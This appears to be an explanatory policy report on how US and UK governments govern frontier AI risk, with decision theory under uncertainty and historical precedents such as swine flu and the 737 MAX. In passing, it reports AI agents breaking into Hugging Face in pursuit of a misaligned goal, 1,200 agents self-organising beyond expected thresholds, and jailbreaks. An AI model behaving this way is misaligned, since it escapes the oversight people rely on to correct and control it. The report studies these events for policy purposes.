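In October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Department of War, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth among the members.

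According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, Trump's announcement gave the force no stated authority or oversight duties, and nothing published by the time of the article gave it a role in enforcing the companies' voluntary safety accord. Formally, it advises and coordinates. But several of its members run agencies that can act against a company, so its advice may amount to a government decision.

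The Force is involved in two reports. Its charter gives it 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what responsibility the federal government should have. The charter already treats industry as the main manager of those risks, which settles part of the question of federal responsibility before the report is written.

At its first meeting, in October, the Force agreed to ask the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for the second report. The report will cover cyber security, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The venture capitalist David Sacks co-chairs the council and also takes part in the Force as an outsider, so the council's advice is not fully independent. The Force also plans a system for AI companies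 to warn the government early about hacks and jailbreaks. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says that appointing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's role and a planned committee on consumer protection partly address this concern, but the committee's job is to coordinate existing agencies.

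#### The British Cabinet

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. This one can settle a dispute between, say, a minister who wants to attract AI companies and one who wants to restrict them, but it cannot give ministers the legal power to block a model.

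UK AISI is likely to be the committee's main technical adviser. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that Burnham read MPs parts of a letter from the institute. In it, the institute said it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham also asked UK AISI to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Outsiders could therefore compare the prime minister's warning with the advice behind it, which they cannot do with CAISSI's unpublished work.

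Burnham also has an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, but its job is to improve public services and promote growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The Cabinet committee has to pursue AI's opportunities as well as manage its risks, so it will face some of the same pressures as the White House group.

### Requests or orders

The Trump administration generally prefers requests. On 29 September, the day companies signed the safety accord, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

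One argument for requests is that they are fast, because officials can make one before a model is released and without finding a legal power that fits the facts. Requests are much faster than the EU's normal procedure, which includes ten working days for a hearing. They are not much faster than an American export order, since Anthropic's models went offline within five hours of the Commerce Department's letter.

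A stronger argument for requests is that they help keep companies cooperating. OpenAI showed officials its plans and its models' capabilities before launching GPT-5.6. Anthropic and OpenAI also reported the cryptographic weaknesses promptly and consulted the government about disclosure. Companies may share less bad news if they expect it to lead to a shutdown.

However, some requests may be effective because of the threat of an order. OpenAI called the staged release voluntary, but Altman told his staff about the government's request 12 days after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models.

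Critics object that informal requests follow no standards. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, has argued that the United States has an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime" built by repurposing existing legal powers. Iwry's description fits the export order better than the request to OpenAI, which used no legal power. Officials can reply that nobody could have written good standards for GPT-5.6 in June, when the testing framework did not yet exist. They have not had that excuse since August, when they finished the framework but kept it secret.

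The lack of an appeal is harder to defend. A company can refuse a request, but a customer officials leave off the list may never learn why and has no formal decision to challenge. American courts offer some protection against threats disguised as requests. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But that rule is about speech, and a developer that has agreed to a request is unlikely to sue the officials who will look at its next model.

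Officials who choose customers one at a time could favour a friendly company and make its rival wait. There is no public evidence that they did so with GPT-5.6, but outsiders cannot check without the partners' names. A government that wants to keep those names secret could still publish its criteria, give rejected customers written reasons and set an end date. None of this would have delayed the preview much.

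Clayton expects mechanisms "developed in dialogue", and has pointed to finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the industry. The comparison partly weakens his case, because those regulators can fine or close banks, which gives the banks a reason to take the dialogue seriously. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton later chaired, also tried voluntary supervision of the largest investment banks from 2004. Christopher Cox, its chairman in 2008, ended the programme during that year's financial crisis and said it had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work".

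## Deciding when the risk is not understood

Officials usually have to choose among these responses before anyone can say how likely the harm is. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed several methods for making such choices. Two officials who accept the same findings can reach opposite decisions because they use different methods.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. In one of his examples of risk, a champagne producer cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows from experience what share will, and can treat the loss as a normal cost. Nobody has that kind of record for disasters involving frontier models.

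Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, uses four categories. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* explains that they depend on how much people know about the possible outcomes and about the likelihood of each.

| | Outcomes well understood | Outcomes poorly understood or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods well understood | Risk: a bank knows how often thieves use stolen passwords and what each theft costs | Ambiguity: everyone expects a chatbot to replace some call-centre jobs, but people disagree about whether that is a harm |
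| Likelihoods poorly understood | Uncertainty: a model could help criminals shut down a hospital, but nobody knows how likely this is | Ignorance: a model does something nobody had thought to test for |

Stirling adds that learning more sometimes makes people less sure. This happened to METR's researchers when they discovered the falsified records at OpenAI.

Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the possible outcomes. The term covers everything in the table except risk. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, helped popularise the idea with *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). A government can measure how often a jailbreak works, but whether the jailbreak will lead to a serious attack is usually deeply uncertain.

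### Four ways to decide

The most familiar method is to compare expected losses. Officials multiply the loss from each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the lowest total. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gave the standard defence. It showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if comparing expected values on some scale of good and bad. Under deep uncertainty, someone has to guess the probabilities.

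Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof. Governments endorsed a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under its Principle 15, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, produced another often-cited statement, which also covers threats to human health. *The Precautionary Principle for Shift-Work Research and Decision-Making* lists four common elements of the principle: preventive action, a burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, a search for alternatives, and more public participation.

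The statistician Leonard Savage described a way to choose between options without probabilities in "The Theory of Statistical Decision" (1951). An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have. Officials work out the largest regret each option could cause and choose the option for which it is smallest.

Officials can also delay a decision while they learn more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974) that keeping a choice open has value in itself if one of the options is irreversible and better information is on the way. Their example was wild land, which an owner can still build on after waiting a year but cannot return to wilderness after building. An AI developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights is in a similar position, because published weights cannot be recalled.

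Waiting has its own problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British Royal Commission on the motor car, which thought dust from untarred roads was the most serious problem. Collingridge wanted people to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply rather than rely on better forecasts, which he did not expect to solve this dilemma of control.

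Collingridge's dilemma affects some AI models much more than others. A developer can withdraw a hosted model like Fable 5 within hours, but not an open-weight one. But dependence on hosted models is growing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small number of models underpin services in healthcare, finance and education, so fixing one after release can disrupt many users at once.

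### A worked decision

Suppose testers report a possible danger in a model that is already in wide use. Leaving it in use causes no harm if it is safe and 50 units of harm if it is dangerous. Withdrawing it causes 5 units either way, because users lose a useful tool. Officials can also suspend it for a test, which causes 1 unit. If the model fails the test, they withdraw it, which brings the total to 6.

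Officials think there is a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous. If the test is perfect, the expected costs are:

- Leave it in use: 0.05 × 50 = 2.5
- Withdraw it: 5
- Suspend and test it: 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25

Suspension is cheapest because officials pay for a withdrawal only when the model needs one.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one misses 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones as dangerous, the same error rates as in the earlier testing example. Suspension then costs an average of 1 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 15 for a dangerous model and 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 for a safe one. At a 5 percent chance of danger, the expected cost is 0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 1.5, or about 2.2. Suspension still has the lowest expected cost, but by a small margin.

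| | Cost if dangerous | Cost if safe | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave in use | 50 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Withdraw | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Suspend, perfect test | 6 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Suspend, imperfect test | 15 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

If the chance that the model is dangerous is 1 percent, leaving it alone has the lowest expected loss even if the test is perfect. With the imperfect test, the option with the lowest expected loss is to leave the model alone below about 4 percent, suspend it between about 4 and 26 percent, and withdraw it immediately above that. Officials who cannot defend an exact probability may still be able to justify placing it in one of these ranges.

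#### Without a probability

Suppose officials refuse to guess a probability and compare regrets instead. If the model is dangerous, the best choice is to withdraw it, at a loss of 5. Leaving it in use then has a regret of 45, and suspending it for a perfect test has a regret of 1. If the model is safe, the best choice is to leave it in use, at no loss. Withdrawing it then has a regret of 5, and suspending it has a regret of 1. The largest regret is 45 for leaving it in use, 5 for withdrawing it and 1 for suspending it.

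Minimizing the worst regret leads officials to choose suspension without estimating how likely the danger is, but only because the test is assumed to be perfect. The imperfect test might pass a dangerous model, for a total cost of 51 and a regret of 46. Withdrawal would then have the smallest worst regret, and officials would withdraw the model even if the chance of danger were one in a million, which few people would accept as a general policy.

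Regret also depends on which options are considered. Suppose a minister suggests letting the model run the power grid, which would save 50 if it is safe and cost 2,000 if it is dangerous. At a 5 percent chance of danger, this has an expected cost of 52.5, far worse than any other option. But if the model is safe, officials who rejected the suggestion would regret missing the saving. The largest regrets become 50 for leaving the model in use, 51 for the perfect test and 55 for withdrawal. Officials would now leave the model in use only because a bad option had been added. Minimising the worst regret is therefore better as a check on a guessed probability than as a replacement for one.

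#### What the result depends on

The case for suspension assumes that a test could change the decision. Otherwise, a suspension only delays it. In June, a comparison with other public models would have been a useful test for the Amazon jailbreak, but nobody had a test that could show whether releasing Fable 5 would eventually lead to a disaster.

A suspension also has to be reversible and cause little loss. At a 5 percent chance of danger, the imperfect test is worthwhile only if the loss from suspension is less than about 1.3. The loss could easily be greater if customers leave for good or a security team misses an attack during the suspension. The calculation also assumes that a suspension stops the harm, which it would not do for an open-weight model.

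The figure of 50 for the harm matters just as much. If the harm from a dangerous model were 500, suspension with the imperfect test would have the lowest expected loss even at a 1 percent chance of danger, at about 2.5 against 5 for either alternative. People who think about AI often disagree about the worst case by far more than a factor of ten. They can't settle that disagreement with this arithmetic, but they can use it to see that they are arguing about the size of the harm and not about the test.

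### The precautionary argument

A precautionary argument for restricting a model has five premises:

1. The model could cause serious or irreversible harm.
2. Officials cannot find out how likely this is before the harm might happen.
3. They should not need proof before acting against a harm of that kind.
4. A restriction would prevent the harm or make it less likely.
5. The restriction would not create comparable risks of its own.

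The first premise is too easy to satisfy unless officials require some evidence, because people can imagine a catastrophe involving almost any frontier model. The *Pfizer* ruling's exclusion of purely hypothetical risks is a reasonable minimum standard. The third premise is a value judgement that most people accept in at least some cases. For example, they don't expect engineers to prove that a bridge will collapse before closing it. The fourth premise fails if attackers can switch to another model.

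Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, attacks the fifth premise in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that every option carries risks, so a strict rule against taking serious risks would forbid all of them, including doing nothing. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from side effects, but other patients die while they wait. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal. In his view, a precautionary rule seems to make the choice clear only because people notice some risks and overlook others. The June order involved a similar trade-off, since it kept criminals away from Fable 5 but also took the model away from the people who repair software.

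Defenders of precaution can appeal to the Rio version, which only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Sunstein does not object to this version, but it does not help an official choose between a warning and a shutdown.

In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that officials should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what that option would provide, and find the worst cases of the other options unacceptable. These conditions could justify withholding the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, if a slightly weaker model is good enough for most legitimate work. The conditions fit the withdrawal of Mythos 5 poorly, because defenders who lost access to it had no equal substitute.

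Stirling sees precaution more as a reason to investigate further than as a rule for choosing. According to *Framing 'fracking'*, he thinks the mere possibility of a concern justifies questions from a wide range of people and more attention to alternatives. In June, officials who followed this advice would have consulted security teams as well as the NSA, and might have found a narrower measure. Sunstein's objection largely does not apply to this approach, because examining the alternatives includes examining the risks of a ban. But the approach takes time, which an official trying to stop a fast-moving attack may not have.

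Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes, provided that officials also weigh the precautions' downsides. The remaining dispute is mostly about the burden of proof. Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe would amount to a ban because, as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid particular harmful behaviour. In the worked example, a model that passes the imperfect test still has about a 1.2 percent chance of being dangerous. A government that puts the burden on developers must therefore specify how much doubt it will accept.

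### How much evidence to wait for

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. They say it arises because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. They make no policy recommendations.

Events since then show how fast the evidence can change. The February 2026 report, which covers research published before December 2025, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. In September, a UN scientific panel co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the safety report, examined the break-in at Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it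 had come together in a real system. The panel uses a broader definition of losing control, so it did not directly contradict the February report. But the matter had become more urgent, and in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), Bengio told governments that they faced an "unprecedented threat".

Good evidence arrived within months, which someone could cite as a reason to wait. But it came from an attack on a real company, and the next attack may do more damage.

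#### The demand for strong evidence

Many people want solid evidence before governments restrict AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should create new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a disaster from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate against.

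Another group, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, took a more qualified position in 2024. They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for less committal ones based on weaker evidence.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect these statements and reply to them. They think the evidence that reaches governments is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study effects that are easy to measure. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. A good record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. Industries have also used calls for more research to delay regulation, as they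 did in the debates over tobacco and climate change.

Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 authors in Bommasani's group had business affiliations that their article did not list. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the article's argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with an AI system, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers work, as a rule on nutrition labels does for food companies. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because many of those rules produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports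 and documented shutdown procedures. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for AI.

California's later choices fit the distinction. A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information.

Developers might object that process rules are a burden, or a first step towards stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers already promise to do much of this work, and that a legislature should go further if later evidence persuades it to. But they take the drawbacks of some of their proposals too lightly. Registering a model takes a little paperwork, but an outside assessment can require access to the model itself, which creates security risks.

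In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors made proposals that are close to these. They wanted governments to:

- encourage testing before release, with testers disclosing who paid them and how much access they had
- require large developers to tell the public more about their safety practices
- monitor harm after release
- protect outside researchers who test models in good faith
- strengthen defences that are worthwhile even without AI, such as ordinary cyber security

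They also acknowledged that industries have used demands for evidence to justify inaction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, likewise supports developer reporting that generates evidence.

The two groups still differ in emphasis. Bommasani's group wants research to concentrate on marginal risk, which Casper's group thinks will always be partly speculative for future systems. Casper's group also defends using computing power to decide which models fall under process rules, while Bommasani's group warns against relying on it alone. But both would have governments gather information now, which makes sense under most of the approaches above. Neither set of proposals settles what an official should do today about a model that has just failed a test, and suspending it would be a substantive decision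 even under good reporting rules.

### Thresholds set in advance

Governments and developers can avoid some of this argument by agreeing beforehand what evidence would justify which response. AI companies call such agreements "if-then commitments" when they make them. For example, a developer may commit that if a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, it will add specified security measures before release. People who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Agreeing beforehand also makes it harder to choose a standard to suit the case, as the Red Book's general guidelines do, because nobody yet knows whose model will be affected.

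At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. The frameworks were to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes. Some of the resulting commitments are strict as written. For example, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until specified safeguards are in place. But *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no authoritative set of thresholds that everyone accepts.

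#### Capability in place of risk

Most of these thresholds are based on what a model can do, not how likely it is to hurt anyone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with British nuclear regulation, in which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Nuclear engineers can estimate such figures partly because they have failure records for pumps and valves. AI developers have nothing comparable, so capability may be the best measure for now. But using it leaves unclear how much risk is tolerable.

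*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The evaluation criticizes OpenAI for not explicitly connecting its capability thresholds to this definition, and recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

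Regulators often use computing power as a proxy for risk because it is easy to measure. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and President Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, but training thresholds do not count that computation. Brundage and colleagues add that a model trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. It is therefore reasonable to require paperwork or testing when a model exceeds a computing threshold, but not to ban it on that basis.

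#### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

A threshold is of little use if the company that wrote it can interpret it freely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can claim to be as careful as its competitors whatever it does. The paper proposes a common procedure for thresholds on hacking, biology and automated AI research, which outsiders could audit now and a public body could enforce later.

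In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reported that Anthropic no longer considered itself bound to pause, citing stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Many close observers thought the company had broken its word, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

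Anthropic's reasons have some merit, since a developer that pauses alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the promise, and officials cannot rely much on a commitment that a company can drop when keeping it puts it at a disadvantage.

A dispute over measurement soon arose under the revised policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's November finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a company report on where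 it stood against the policy. Anthropic had given METR the data for the study but redacted much of the published version, so other outsiders could not easily check either view.

A government could do better by publishing the threshold, naming an assessor other than the developer, and stating what happens when a model crosses the threshold. In the worked example, officials could announce that they will suspend a model if an independent assessor puts the chance of serious danger above 4 percent. They would have to revise the figure as tests improved and costs changed. Executive Order 14409 names an independent assessor, but its threshold is classified and crossing it leads only to voluntary testing.

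Even a good threshold covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. A threshold based on an individual agent's hacking skill would not have covered 1,200 agents organising themselves on a message board. Officials therefore also need a way to act on unexpected findings.

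## How governments handled warnings about earlier technologies

Officials had to act on unexpected findings long before frontier models existed. Four American cases are well documented: genetic engineering in the 1970s, swine flu in 1976, two papers on bird flu in 2011 and 2012, and the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. At a conference in June 1973, some of them worried that altered bacteria might infect laboratory staff or the public. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking it to study the problem, and *Science* published the letter.

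In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and giving them DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours. Nobody had found a harmful organism made this way, and the committee wrote that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

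In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. The guidelines bound the scientists NIH funded but not private companies.

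Later tests were reassuring. In one, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

The people assessing the danger of recombinant DNA experiments were mostly the scientists who wanted to do them, and NIH both funded and regulated the work. The organisers of the Asilomar conference also kept biological weapons off the agenda, which made agreement easier. The closest thing to an outside check came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council asked Harvard and MIT in July 1976 to hold off on the riskier experiments. A review board of local residents heard both sides for several months and then recommended allowing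 the experiments with extra precautions.

### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, found swine flu in samples from four men, including the one recruit who died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and few people under 50 had any immunity to it.

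*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) is the fullest account of the US response to swine flu in 1976. Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed the participants at the request of the next health secretary. By March, investigators had found 13 sick men and perhaps 500 infected recruits at Fort Dix, but no human outbreak anywhere else in the world.

#### The probabilities nobody mentioned

CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 percent, but none of them said so. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence should lead them to store the vaccine instead of injecting it, but got no answer.

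CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo proposing to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. He described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and asked for a decision within two weeks. Manufacturers had to secure eggs for growing the vaccine by then, but the government could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to use it.

When Health Secretary David Mathews asked for the probability, an official replied, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean more than zero, which he thought was enough to justify action. The same day he wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year, though no expert had given him grounds for such certainty.

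President Ford was also told that the probability was unknown. On 24 March he asked a room of experts, which did not include Alexander, whether to go ahead. Every hand went up, and Ford announced the programme that afternoon. One of the experts later regretted not saying that they should wait until they were sure the threat was real.

In July, with no new outbreak, Ford asked whether anything had changed. His officials told him that a pandemic was still possible and that its probability was still unknown. Most specialists thought the probability was falling every week, but Ford could not see this because nobody had given him an initial estimate.

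An estimate of the chance of an epidemic would not necessarily have stopped the vaccination programme. In a 1976 paper, Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet assumed a 10 percent chance and found that offering the vaccine to everyone would not bring the greatest net benefit. They found that a programme for adults aged 25 and over would be worth its cost if more than 59 percent of them accepted the vaccine.

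#### Why the programme stopped

Vaccination began on 1 October, after a long delay over who would pay if the vaccine injured people. In the third week of November, a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, after a swine flu shot. More cases followed, and officials suspended the programme on 16 December. By then more than 40 million people had been vaccinated against a pandemic that never came. Officials later estimated that vaccination raised the risk of the syndrome about elevenfold, to around 1 in 105,000, with a risk of death of about 1 in 2 million.

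A rough calculation shows why the side effect mattered so much by December. *The Swine Flu Program* (Staats, 1977), a report by the head of Congress's audit agency, put American deaths in the 1957 flu pandemic at 69,800. A 2 percent chance of a similar pandemic means about 1,400 expected deaths. If vaccination prevented only a tenth of them, it would save about 140 people, compared with about 20 deaths from the side effect among 40 million recipients. On these figures, the vaccine would cause more deaths than it prevented only if the chance of a pandemic was below about 0.3 percent. After ten months without an outbreak, the chance may well have been that low.

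Thirty years later, Sencer and a former colleague defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). They argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They also recall the fear that flu would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccination, which is a serious objection to storing the vaccine, since it took two weeks to work. Their claim that CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic is less convincing, because Sencer's memo gave the pandemic's death toll in the second item on its list of facts.

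The World Health Organization looked at the same outbreak and recommended waiting. *WHO Knows Best* (Dehner, 2010) attributes that advice to limits on what member states could produce, so the advice is weak evidence that the science favoured waiting.

### The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed almost 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, though it rarely infected people. That year Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin, both with NIH money, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads in people. The work showed that a dangerous strain might evolve in nature, but the details could also help someone make one on purpose.

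The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, whether the teams should publish. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to official statements in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013), the health department agreed and passed the advice to the teams and journals, who did not have to follow it. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

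In March 2012 the board met again to consider revised papers, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data and methods after some corrections.

In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority and minority disagreed about what the experiment had shown as well as about how to weigh risks and benefits. The majority thought that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. It also thought that the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that secrecy could damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's virus appeared to have both properties, and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the data soon.

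Withholding the details would also have kept them from many of the people tracking the virus. In December the government had said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people who needed them, but in March the board still described this as a "critical need".

The health secretary accepted the new advice in April, and both papers were out by the end of June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his final paper to *Science*. The day before the board announced its new advice, the US government issued a policy requiring agencies to review risky research on 15 pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Agencies would look for risks while research was under way, when there were still more options than publishing or withholding the results.

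Nobody is known to have misused the papers. This is reassuring, but it does not show that the risk was negligible.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2019

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the problem. It completed a risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed it.

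The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, Europe on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March.

Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA after both crashes, told Congress that the agency had thought its November directive was sufficient, Aerospace America reported. But the FAA had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The estimate of 15 crashes therefore seems to have been for crashes that could happen even with the directive in force.

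By this estimate, another crash within months was unlikely. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, fifteen crashes is about one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. With about 350 aircraft in service, the chance of a crash during an eight-month wait for new software would be roughly 2.4 percent.

The expected number of crashes depends heavily on how many crews are assumed to react in time. If half would fail to do so, instead of one in 100, the expected number in those eight months rises fiftyfold, to about 1.2. Nobody knew the true figure, and the crew in Indonesia had faced several alarms at once. Officials could have learned more from testing ordinary pilots in a simulator than from a better estimate of how long the fleet would last.

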